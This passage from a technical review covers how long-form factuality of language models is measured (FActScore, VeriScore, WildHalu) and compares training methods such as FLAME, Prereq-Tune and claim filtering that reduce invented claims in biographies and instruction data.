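In the Biography test, a model writes a short biography of each of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements and because the people can range from famous to obscure. In an earlier round with human annotators, ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known.

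*WildHallucinations*, or WildHalu (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), covers a wider range of subjects. It uses 7,917 names collected from real conversations between users and chatbots, including companies, cameras, fossils and software. Because 52% of them have no Wikipedia page, the evidence comes from a Google search. The prompt asks the model to write what it knows about the subject "in a paragraph".

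*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) combined Biography with a random sample of 500 WildHalu subjects, and Becker and colleagues did the same. Scores on the two tests are not comparable. After ordinary instruction tuning, one of Becker and colleagues' models had 77% of its claims supported on WildHalu but only 36% on Biography. People seem to be a hard subject in general, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 67% on people and 86% on places in Zhao and colleagues' results.

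### What counts as a claim, and what counts as an error

The first step, splitting the text into claims, can change the score even when the text stays the same. Splitting a description of the University of Cambridge, for example, produced the claim that it is a university and several nearly identical claims about its famous buildings. Easy claims like these raise the score. Opinions and figures of speech lower it because no source can confirm them.

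*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim must describe a single event or state in enough detail to identify what it refers to. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. An earlier tool, SAFE, had extracted "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better" as claims. Human raters comparing the two methods' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time, even for biographies. Becker and colleagues use VeriScore's instructions for extracting claims, but not its final score.

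Checkers also need a rule for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes. Min and colleagues count them as unsupported. Becker and colleagues, following Wu and colleagues' software, label them "Not known" and leave them out of every figure. The choice can change the measured accuracy a lot. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from model responses against search results. The evidence supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and was inconclusive for the other 135. The share of supported claims is 55% if the inconclusive ones count as unsupported and 95% if they are left out.

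Neither rule is right in every case. Counting an inconclusive claim as an error is unfair when the search missed a good source. But a claim can also be inconclusive because the model invented a detail so obscure that nobody has written about it, and leaving out such claims hides some of the fabrication that the test is meant to find.

### Saying less

Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography are less accurate than earlier ones. They suggest this is because basic facts, such as nationality and profession, come first and are common in pretraining text, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. A model can therefore raise its score by stopping sooner. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that the share of supported claims in biographies fell from about 94.5% when the model wrote 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500.

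Models with similar accuracy scores can make very different numbers of true claims. Alpaca and Vicuna, two fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters each, both scored around 40% on Biography in 2023. Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography, of which roughly 7 were true, while Vicuna made about 46, of which roughly 18 were true.

VeriScore's final score tries to correct for this by also rewarding coverage. For a response with $|A|$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, it combines precision $P$ with recall $R$:

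$$P = \frac{S}{|A|}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$K$ is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full marks on coverage. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for that kind of prompt, which was 26 for biographies. A biography with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.56, while one with 26 supported claims and 14 unsupported ones scores 0.79. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this correction replaces a bias towards short answers with one towards long answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 across their tests and another 56.0, a gap they attribute to the first version's shorter responses. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, running it with GPT-5.

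Wu and colleagues report the supported share as truthfulness and measure informativeness separately. They ask GPT-4o which of two answers gives the reader more information, and instruct it to ignore whether the content is true. Using separate measures shows the trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness, though a longer answer full of invented content can still be judged more informative.

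### Declining to answer

Researchers also disagree about how to score refusals. Min and colleagues leave them out of the average, while Becker and colleagues count each one as fully supported. If a model declines four prompts out of ten and averages 50% on the rest, it scores 50% under the first rule and 70% under the second. A model that refused every prompt would score 100% under the second rule. Zhao and colleagues use a strict variant that gives a response 1 point if every claim in it is correct and 0 if any claim is wrong or the model declines.

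Leaving refusals out does not solve the problem, because models tend to refuse the harder prompts, so the average covers only the easier ones. On the full WildHalu test, Claude 3 Haiku scored 93.4% while answering 73% of the prompts, and GPT-4o scored 92.3% while answering 95%. Zhao and colleagues then compared the five leading models on the 5,891 subjects that all five had answered. Haiku's score barely changed, at 93.7%, while GPT-4o's rose to 95.1%. GPT-4o had scored lower on the full test because it answered prompts about difficult subjects that Haiku refused.

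### A worked example

Becker and colleagues' results on Biography show how much these choices can matter. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 3 4B on ordinary instruction data and another on a version rewritten to remove claims the base model could not reliably recall, which turned some responses into refusals. The first copy had a FActScore of 34.1 and the second 76.4, which looks as if the share of true claims had more than doubled.

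The second model declined 252 of the 500 prompts, however, and each refusal counted as a perfect answer. Removing them gives its average on the 248 prompts it did answer:

$$\frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{248} \approx 52.4$$

The same calculation gives 33.6 for the first model, which declined four prompts. The score on answered prompts therefore improved by about 19 points, compared with 42 for the published score. If the second model's answers had been no better than the first's, its 252 refusals would still have raised its published score to about 67.

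The claim counts are more informative. Dividing the number of supported claims by the pooled supported-claim rate gives the total number of claims, and subtracting the supported claims from that total gives the number judged false. With ordinary training, 5,061 claims were supported, which is 36.0% of about 14,060. With the rewritten data, 2,561 were supported, which is 56.2% of about 4,560. In the table below, the FActScore, the supported claims and the supported-claim rate are published figures, and the other figures are calculated.

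| Biography, 500 prompts | Ordinary data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, refusals counted as perfect | 34.1 | 76.4 |
| Prompts answered | 496 | 248 |
| Average score on answered prompts | 33.6 | 52.4 |
| Supported-claim rate | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Claims judged false | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Supported claims per answer | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Claims judged false per answer | about 18 | about 8 |

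The number of true claims halved, and the number of false ones fell by more than three quarters. Each of the second model's biographies contained about as many true claims as the first model's and fewer than half as many false ones. The reduction in false claims is real, but the two models did not write about the same people. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the people the second model declined to describe were ones about whom the first model had made things up. The remaining people were presumably better known, and the first model may also have done better on them than its overall average suggests. To measure how much the second model's writing improved, the two models would have to be compared only on the 248 people it described, as in Zhao and colleagues' comparison on shared subjects.

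Refusals distort the result much less on WildHalu, where the second model declined only 55 prompts. Its published score was 9.7 points higher than the first model's. The same calculation gives a gap of about 8 points on answered prompts.

### How often the checker is wrong

Zhao and colleagues manually reviewed the claims that their checker had marked as unsupported, for 50 subjects and three models. Between 19% and 27% of these claims were not mistakes. In about half of these cases the search had missed the relevant evidence, and in the others the checker had misjudged it. The review did not cover claims marked as supported, so it does not measure how many false claims the checker accepted. For a model like GPT-4o, with fewer than 8% of its claims marked unsupported, the wrongly marked claims lower the score by only about 1.5 points. They could lower it far more for a small model on Biography,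 where most claims are marked unsupported.

An automatic checker can estimate the total score accurately while misjudging many individual claims. Human annotators gave ChatGPT's biographies a FActScore of 58.3, and the checker closest to that total gave 58.7. Yet it scored only about 70 out of 100 on F1 for finding unsupported claims, a measure that combines the share of unsupported claims it caught with the share of claims it flagged that were in fact unsupported. Its total was still close because it wrongly passed about as many claims as it wrongly failed. Using ChatGPT as the checker raised the F1 score to 80 but overestimated the total by almost 7 points, because most of its mistakes were wrongly passed claims.

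Running the same checker on every model makes comparisons fairer, but only if it makes similar errors on each of them. Another of Min and colleagues' checkers scored PerplexityAI, a system with web search, at 71.6, close to the human rating of 71.5, but scored ChatGPT at 75.4, which was 17 points too high. As a result, it ranked ChatGPT above PerplexityAI, while the human ratings put PerplexityAI first. Fine-tuning can change how long, how vague and how obscure a model's claims are, so a difference between two versions of one model could partly come from the checker's errors.

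These error rates date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger checkers should do better. The rates are still relevant to recent results because Becker and colleagues (2026) verified claims with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Human annotators also disagree on some claims. In Min and colleagues' study, two annotators gave the same verdict on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which system had written the text.

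### One named subject at a time

Biography and WildHalu test only how well a model describes a single named person or thing, which may not predict how well it handles other requests, such as explaining why the sky is blue or how to challenge a tax bill. Song and colleagues tested 16 models on several kinds of prompt and found that the rankings differed between them. GPT-4o was well ahead of the open model Mixtral 8x7B on biographies (56.7 against 42.5 on VeriScore's scale), but the two tied at 51.5 on requests from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

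Part of the difficulty is that explanations are hard to split into separate claims. Claims taken from answers to "explain it simply" questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for biographies, and many link two facts. A checker can confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that people regard him as a great martial artist, but still find no evidence that the victory "solidified" his reputation. Song and colleagues conclude that their method often cannot distinguish false claims of this kind from ones that are merely hard to verify.

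A biography is in some ways like a series of answers to short factual questions, such as where the person was born, what they did and which prizes they won. Harm on these two tests would therefore show that the effect of unknown facts persists when the format changes, but it would be weaker evidence that the effect extends to advice, explanation or argument.

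## Do unfamiliar biographies in training make long answers less accurate?

Developers who want a model to write biographies usually train it on Wikipedia text, which covers many people the base model knows little about. A short-answer example contains at most one unfamiliar claim, but a biography of an obscure person can contain a dozen or more. If the short-answer results extend to long text, training on such biographies should make the model less accurate when it writes about other people.

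### Errors about less familiar subjects

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write long answers using two datasets, WikiBios for biographies and WikiPlots for the plots of films and books. They measured how unfamiliar a test subject was by having the base model write two responses about it and averaging the number of false claims.

As the subjects became less familiar, the fine-tuned model made fewer true claims and more false ones. Kang and colleagues also observe, from three sample plot summaries, that its answers stayed about equally detailed, as the blind-guess hypothesis would predict for a model trained on detailed responses. Asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. A model with more cautious training replied only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets,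 which is not quite right but contains much less made-up detail.

This experiment varied how familiar the test subjects were but used a single set of supervised training responses, so it did not test whether training on fewer unfamiliar subjects would change the result. Models tend to do worse on obscure people in any case, as the earlier results for ChatGPT showed. The result therefore fits the hypothesis but does not establish that unfamiliar training examples are the cause.

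### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

Kang and colleagues did vary the unfamiliar examples when training a reward model, a network that reads a response and predicts a score for it. They wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach the main model to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong. For short answers, they had replaced unfamiliar answers with "I don't know". Doing the same for a biography would mean rewriting it to keep only the familiar claims, which takes a lot of work.

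They instead gave each response 2 points for every true claim and took away 3 for every false one. If a claim has probability $p$ of being true, including it raises the expected score only when

$$2p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.6$$

This reward should teach a model to omit claims it is less than 60% sure of. But checking every response with FActScore during reinforcement learning would be too slow, so a reward model predicts the score, and the reward model has gaps in its own knowledge. As in the short-answer tests, if the unfamiliar claims in its training data are mostly true, it learns to predict high scores for unfamiliar material in general, and so rewards the main model for inventing claims.

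To test this, the team trained two reward models using the same prompts and scoring. The standard one learned from GPT-3.5's responses, which could include true claims that Llama 2 could not recognise. The "conservative" one learned from responses by its own base model, Llama 2 7B. Because the model generating the responses had the same gaps in knowledge as the reward model, responses about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and received low scores.

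The standard reward model greatly overestimated the true score on unfamiliar subjects, but the conservative one did not. The team then used each reward model to continue training the same fine-tuned model. The figures below are the average shares of claims that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
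| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The two models trained by reinforcement learning made about the same number of true claims, so the conservative reward model helped by reducing the number of false ones, and it did this at every level of familiarity.

Unfamiliar high-scoring examples plausibly explain the difference, but a closer match between training and use could also improve the conservative reward model's predictions on its own. That model was trained on Llama 2's own writing, which resembles the text it later had to judge, while the standard one was trained on GPT-3.5's. The experiment also concerns errors in the reward, so it does not show whether unfamiliar biographies reduce accuracy when a model learns to reproduce them directly.

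### Training on a model's own biographies

A more direct test is to change the biographies the model learns to reproduce. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this in a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. The base model wrote one set of training biographies from its own parameters, after seeing a few examples, and the other with the help of passages from a search system. The second set should be more accurate but also contain more facts unfamiliar to the model.

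They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In one version, the base model wrote both responses, and the preferred response was the one with the higher FActScore. In the other, the preferred response was always the one written with search results.

| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
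|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with search results | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on search-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by accuracy | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, search-based preferred to own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the search-based biographies, which were more accurate, produced the less accurate model. In supervised fine-tuning, the gap was only 2.2 points. The two models made almost the same number of true claims, but the one trained on search-based biographies made about two more false ones. With 183 test people, a gap this small is suggestive at best.

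The gap in DPO is much larger, at 18 points. Some of it may come from length, since the model trained to prefer search-based biographies made about 48 claims per biography, while the other model made about 36. But the model that made more claims also made fewer true ones in total, which length alone would not explain. Lin and colleagues attribute the harm in both cases to facts the model did not know. They inferred this from the use of search results and did not sort individual claims into known and unknown.

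### From biographies to general instructions

Lin and colleagues then built a full training method, also called FLAME, for Llama 2 70B. They started with 3,200 requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote the responses. A model first identified the requests that called for factual answers, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", and separated them from requests such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual request, the researchers replaced the human response with ten from the base model, which wrote each one after seeing five similar examples. They kept the human responses to the other requests.

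The model was then trained with one round of DPO on two kinds of preference pairs. The first kind favored responses that followed the instruction well, as judged by the model itself. The second, used only for factual requests, favored responses in which a search-based checker found a higher share of true claims. Accuracy pairs were discarded if their two responses differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

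| Llama 2 70B | Biography FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, five examples in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human responses | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuned with FLAME's responses | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Human responses, then ordinary DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Full FLAME | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Fine-tuning on human responses lowered the score by 8.4 points, and replacing the factual ones with the model's own recovered more than half of the loss. The replacement also shortened biographies from about 48 claims to 39. The human responses may therefore have lowered the score by teaching the model to write more, as well as by containing facts it didn't know. On FAVA, a set of 141 requests that call for factual knowledge, the replacement barely changed the score (54.4 with human responses and 54.2 with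 FLAME's).

The full method scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than ordinary fine-tuning followed by ordinary DPO. On general requests, a GPT-4 judge chose the full method's answers 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy did not seem to make the model less helpful.

Later attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt FLAME at 70 billion parameters. Their version of the full procedure scored 54.2 on biographies, above the published 47.9, and they conclude that the accuracy gain holds up. But their model won only 37.7% of the helpfulness comparisons, so the claim about helpfulness does not. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 4B, Becker and colleagues found that 34.0% of claims in biographies were supported after FLAME's supervised stage, against 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Liu,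 Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, also found it slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when they trained Llama 3 8B to write biographies (30.3% against 32.7%).

Unfamiliar facts could still be harmful despite these results. A base model's own biographies contain many mistakes (22 false claims per biography in the pilot), and FLAME's supervised stage trains the model to repeat them. This improves accuracy only if the benefit of removing unfamiliar facts outweighs the harm of adding false ones, which it may not for smaller models, since they make more mistakes.

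### Learning the facts before the task

Liu and colleagues kept the unfamiliar facts but taught them to the model before training it to write biographies, a method called Prereq-Tune. If unfamiliarity causes the harm, the harm should then disappear.

The method uses adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers can train, attach and remove while the base model's parameters $\theta_0$ stay fixed. A knowledge adapter first learns the facts as separate statements and short passages, each in several paraphrases. The team then freezes it and trains a skill adapter on top to write the biographies:

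$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\, D_{\text{know}})$$

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\, D_{\text{task}})$$

$D_{\text{know}}$ contains the facts, $D_{\text{task}}$ contains the requests and finished biographies, and $L$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. By the second step, every fact in the biographies is already available, so the skill adapter does not need to memorise or guess it. When the model is used, the team removes the knowledge adapter and keeps the skill adapter. The team hopes that the skill adapter, having learned to draw on the knowledge adapter, will draw on the base model's knowledge instead.

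To strengthen this dependence, Liu and colleagues used fictional people and gave each several versions of their life. For example, one knowledge adapter might hold only Avery Linwood's birth year, and another only her birthplace. The request is the same both times, but the target biography mentions only the fact that the current adapter holds. The skill adapter can therefore get both biographies right only by using the fact stored in the knowledge adapter. Real people would not work because the base model may have already learned their birthplaces.

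The main tests used Llama 3 8B. The ordinary training set covered 397 people, and the other covered 397 fictional people. The model then wrote about 183 real people. A second set of tests covered diseases and medicines. The scoring followed FActScore but left out vague or subjective claims such as "she continues to inspire new generations".

| Training data and method | Biographies, % of claims true | Claims per biography | Medical answers, % of claims true |
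|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, ordinary fine-tuning | 32.7 | 20.8 | 69.9 |
| Wikipedia, popular subjects only | 41.2 | 15.4 | 65.9 |
| Wikipedia paraphrased by GPT-4 | 34.8 | 19.7 | 68.0 |
| Fictional subjects, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 | 20.6 | 64.4 |
| Fictional subjects, Prereq-Tune | 45.3 | 16.0 | 74.4 |

The most useful comparison for the effect of unfamiliar facts is between the paraphrased Wikipedia biographies and the fictional ones under ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the fictional biographies produced a share of true claims 19 percentage points lower, a drop of more than half. GPT-4's style and longer answers can't easily explain this gap, because GPT-4 wrote both sets and the resulting models made about the same number of claims.

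The comparison has three weaknesses. Liu and colleagues chose the training settings for most methods by testing several on a validation set, but the ordinary run on fictional people reused the settings from Prereq-Tune, which may not have suited it. Each fictional person also appeared in several biographies with different selections of facts, and without the knowledge adapters the model had no information about which selection a biography would contain. Finally, fictional people are an extreme case because every fact about them was new to the model, whereas real training biographies mix familiar and unfamiliar facts.

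The model had also learned a good part of the fictional material. It reproduced 33% of the names and other entities in the fictional biographies, compared with about 10% for a model that had never seen them. This agrees with the short-answer experiments, where the harm appeared as models learned the unknown facts.

Liu and colleagues also scored real people with little-visited Wikipedia pages separately. For this group, training on fictional people instead of Wikipedia lowered accuracy by 8 points, from 16.8% to 8.7%. The loss over the whole test set was 17 points, so it must have been larger among better-known people. Learned guessing would mainly affect answers about people the model knows little about, so this pattern suggests that training on fictional people also made the model worse at producing facts it already had. The evidence of forgetting is indirect, because they did not test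 the same facts before and after training. Accuracy on obscure people also had less room to fall because it was so low to begin with.

Prereq-Tune got the best results in the comparison when trained on the same fictional biographies. Its answers were shorter than those from ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which could inflate its accuracy, so the researchers also trained models to write biographies of different lengths. Prereq-Tune was the most accurate at each length. Adding more fictional people to the training data made Prereq-Tune more accurate and ordinary fine-tuning less accurate.

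Other checks show which parts of the method matter:

- With only separate statements in the knowledge stage, accuracy on biographies was 38.8%, and with only passages it was 39.8%. Using both gave 45.3%.
- Merging the two stages into a single adapter, tested on short questions only, gave 40.7% accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 46.4% and the full method 47.9%.
- The skill adapter alone reproduced 10.8% of the fictional entities, about the same as a model that had never seen them, so it seems to have picked up very few of the invented facts.
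- A skill adapter trained on medical subjects still reached 44.1% on biographies.
- In Qwen 2.5 14B, accuracy on biographies was 25.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia and 39.2% after Prereq-Tune.

The checks support the idea that the harm depends on what the model knows when it learns the task, but they do not show whether learned guessing or interference causes it. The knowledge adapter removes the need to guess, but it also stores the new facts. Because the team then detaches the adapter, those facts have less chance to interfere with old ones.

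The results are less clear with real data. Restricting the Wikipedia training set to people with well-visited pages raised accuracy on biographies by 8.5 points, but the answers also became a quarter shorter. The same restriction lowered accuracy on medical subjects by 4 points. In both cases the restriction also reduced the amount of training data, and page views are only a rough guide to what a model knows.

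### True claims that the model does not recognise

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) varied how familiar the claims in real biographies were to the model, and controlled for length. The experiment started with three models already fine-tuned for conversation, from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 families, each with about 7 billion parameters. It compared training on Wikipedia text with training on a version that kept only the claims the model seemed to treat as true.

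To find unfamiliar claims, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict whether a statement is true from the model's internal activity as it processes the statement. They trained the probes on a separate group of subjects. The researchers treated every Wikipedia claim as true, so a claim that a probe classified as false was probably one the model did not recognise. They matched the number of claims in each training response across the conditions, and also ran the experiment on plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The table gives the percentage of correct claims when the trained models wrote about new subjects.

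| Subject | Training claims | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Unfiltered Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Biographies | Recognised claims only | 66.9 | 42.6 | none left |
| Plots | Unfiltered Wikipedia | 34.4 | 21.4 | 25.8 |
| Plots | Recognised claims only | 64.8 | 36.9 | 37.3 |
| Medical terms | Unfiltered Wikipedia | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Medical terms | Recognised claims only | 64.1 | 54.8 | 54.7 |

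Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons. One entry is missing because the probe for Llama 2 rejected every claim in the biographies. Gemma's gain on biographies is the least certain, because its results varied by several points between runs.

The filter may have changed more than how familiar the claims were to the model. The unfiltered version used the first claims in each article, while the filtered version used the claims that the probe rated most likely to be true. Those could be more general statements, which are easier to get right about anyone. A probe also tests whether a model recognises a claim, which is easier than producing it unprompted, so some facts that SLiCK would label Unknown could pass this filter.

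Length has a strong effect on accuracy here too. Before the new training, Mistral made 63 claims per biography, and 29.6% of them were correct. Training on unfiltered Wikipedia text cut the number of claims to about 10 and raised accuracy to 54.9%, so unfamiliar facts can do harm even while overall accuracy improves. The results for plot summaries are harder to explain by length, because Llama 2's summaries became less than half as long but their accuracy fell from 47.4% to 25.8%.

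The experiment also repeated FLAME's comparison between training on true text and training on a model's own text. Randomly chosen claims from biographies the models wrote gave better results than Wikipedia for Gemma and Llama 2, and about the same for Mistral. Filtering the model's own claims with a probe worked best, with 76.6% for Mistral. Filtering them against Wikipedia gave 69.5% for Mistral, even though it left fewer false claims in the training data. Mistral declined more than a quarter of the biography requests after training on either filtered set.

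*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) applied a similar principle by training models only on the parts of a response they could get right. Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 51% to 87%, but its answers became much less complete. The accuracy figures also combine biographies with mathematics, medicine and programming.

The results from fictional biographies and filtered Wikipedia text are good evidence that unfamiliar facts can lower the accuracy of long answers even when the number of claims stays about the same. The size of the effect in ordinary training is much less certain. Supervised training on search-based biographies lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the FLAME pilot, while training on wholly fictional ones lowered it by 19. The models and training settings differed, but the gap is what one would expect if the harm grows with the amount of unfamiliar material a model learns. Testing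 that properly would require biographies with different proportions of unknown claims, and a check on whether the model can still answer questions about people it knew before.

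## What happens when unfamiliar claims are removed from instruction data?

Unlike biographies, which consist almost entirely of facts, ordinary instruction data mixes facts with advice, explanation and opinion. A single response can contain both claims that are familiar to the base model and claims that aren't. Wu and colleagues give an example from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 requests and responses selected or written by hand. One response cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" as evidence that glial cells in the brain migrate. A base model may well have learned about the cells, but it probably can't recall the reference. Discarding the whole response would also remove an example of how to answer, so Wu and colleagues, and later Becker and colleagues, removed individual claims and trained models on the rest.

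### Finding the claims a model does not know

SLiCK requires a question and a short reference answer, and a sentence in the middle of a response doesn't come with them. Wu and colleagues instead used the probabilities that the base model assigns to the words of a claim. Their measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), comes from earlier work on finding errors in a model's own output.

A language model first splits the response into atomic claims. At each token of a claim, the base model lists its most probable tokens for that position. A second model then compares the text containing each alternative with the original text. It judges whether the alternative keeps the meaning, contradicts it or does neither:

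$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{x' \in M_j} P(x' \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{x' \in M_j \cup N_j} P(x' \mid x_{<j})}, \qquad U(c) = 1 - \prod_{x_j \in c} \text{CCP}(x_j)$$

Here $M_j$ contains the alternatives to token $x_j$ that keep the meaning, $N_j$ contains those that contradict it, and $x_{<j}$ is the text before the token. $U(c)$ is the model's uncertainty about the claim $c$.

For example, after "Paris has", a model might give a probability of 0.3 to "2", 0.1 to "two", 0.5 to "3" and 0.1 to "about". If the claim is "Paris has 2 million inhabitants", "2" and "two" agree with it and "3" contradicts it. The word "about" does neither, so the calculation ignores it. The ratio is therefore 0.4 divided by 0.9, or 0.44, and if no other word is in doubt, the uncertainty is 0.56. Ignoring words like "about" keeps a claim from looking unfamiliar merely because the model might have phrased it differently.

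In a method called UNITcut, Wu and colleagues removed the most uncertain quarter of the claims in each dataset (those with $U$ above the 75th percentile). They used a relative cutoff because no fixed value of $U$ separates known claims from unknown ones. GPT-4o then turned the remaining claims into a fluent answer, or wrote an apology if none remained.

Because the cutoff is a percentile, the method removes a quarter of the claims whether the model knows most of the dataset or very little of it. CCP also depends on the preceding text, which is a problem for reasoning. If a response wrongly works out that a = 3 and then adds 1 to get b = 4, the second step can look certain because it follows from the first. Wu and colleagues restrict the method to requests for information, which make up only 171 of the 1,022 examples in their copy of LIMA.

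Recall Rewrite, the main method that Becker and colleagues propose, is closer to SLiCK because it tests whether the base model can produce the fact. For each factual claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions that the claim would answer, and the base model answers each one twice. GPT-5 mini then marks every answer as agreeing with the claim, contradicting it or being unrelated. If $a_j$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of agreeing and contradicting answers to question $j$, the claim counts as known when

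$$\#\{j : a_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \#\{j : d_j \ge 1\} \le 2$$

A claim counts as known only if at least two of the five questions get an answer that agrees with it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. Two agreeing answers are required because a single question might give the answer away, and up to two contradicting answers are allowed because some questions are so open that several answers are correct. GPT-5 mini then deletes the unknown claims and keeps the rest of the response as close to the original as it can. If too little remains, it writes a refusal.

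One response in the training data included the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten answers from the base model, Qwen 3 4B, gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. The claim was true, but Recall Rewrite deleted it because the model could not recall it.

Some deletions are mistakes. Another response said that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but the questions also asked for the city, and three of them were answered with the wrong city, so the claim failed the test. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed for Qwen, about 5% had at least six agreeing answers out of ten, and 19% had no contradicting answer. The test also classifies more facts as unknown than SLiCK does, since SLiCK would label a fact WeaklyKnown after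 a single correct sample.

Becker and colleagues' counts indicate how much unknown material ordinary instruction data contains. They used Open Assistant, the collection of human-written responses on which Lin and colleagues built FLAME. Its roughly 3,500 responses contained 64,301 claims, of which 62% depended on knowledge that the request did not supply. About a fifth of these were unknown to Qwen 3 4B. Unknown claims made up 13% of all claims for that model and 12% for OLMo 3 7B, which is somewhat larger. The share could be much higher in the short-answer experiments, where half or even all of the training answers could be unknown.

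### Removing the most uncertain quarter

Wu and colleagues trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, for three epochs on original and filtered versions of the same data. Most of the data came from LFRQA, a collection of 14,016 questions with long, human-written answers in seven fields, including medicine, finance and technology. They used 10%, 40%, 70% or all of LFRQA, with and without LIMA, and scored the resulting 16 pairs of models on Biography and WildHalu.

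Truthfulness, the share of claims that are supported, rose in all 32 comparisons after filtering. The average gain was 11.3 points on Biography and 6.4 on WildHalu, and Llama gained more than Qwen on both. Neither test closely resembles the training questions, so unfamiliar claims about medicine or finance seem to have made the models less accurate when they described people.

The table shows the Biography scores after training on LFRQA alone. The scores for filtered data are the original scores plus the published gains.

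| Share of LFRQA used | Llama, original data | Llama, filtered data | Qwen, original data | Qwen, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.54 | 59.71 | 41.14 | 55.46 |
| 40% | 53.41 | 65.53 | 51.11 | 61.48 |
| 70% | 49.15 | 70.03 | 50.64 | 56.94 |
| 100% | 50.15 | 70.54 | 49.55 | 54.40 |

As the amount of training data grew tenfold, Llama's truthfulness fell by about 6 points with the original data but rose by about 11 with the filtered data. Longer training on more examples can't explain the fall, because the filtered runs used the same number of examples and epochs. The largest gain from filtering was 20.88 points, at 70% of LFRQA.

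Qwen's score on the original data, by contrast, rose from 41.14 to 49.55 as the data grew, and its gain from filtering shrank from 14.32 points to 4.85. Wu and colleagues suggest that more of the same dataset is unfamiliar to weaker models, which could explain why more LFRQA harmed Llama and not Qwen. It does not explain why Qwen's gain from filtering shrank, because if each unfamiliar claim added to the harm, removing more of them should have helped more.

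Filtering made Llama's answers considerably less informative. Wu and colleagues scored informativeness by comparing each model's answers with those of a model trained on LIMA and counting wins plus half the ties, so a score of 50 would mean the two were equal. Llama's score fell in all 16 comparisons, by between 5.6 and 17.5 points. Its biographies, for example, scored 15.6 after training on all of LFRQA and 10.0 after training on the filtered version. Qwen's score rose in 11 comparisons and fell in 5, with changes ranging from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 8.9.

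Qwen often became both more truthful and more informative, which makes it harder to argue that the truthfulness gain comes simply from saying less. But filtering also removes a quarter of the claims in the training responses, and GPT-4o rewrites the responses that lost claims, replacing the human authors' style with its own.

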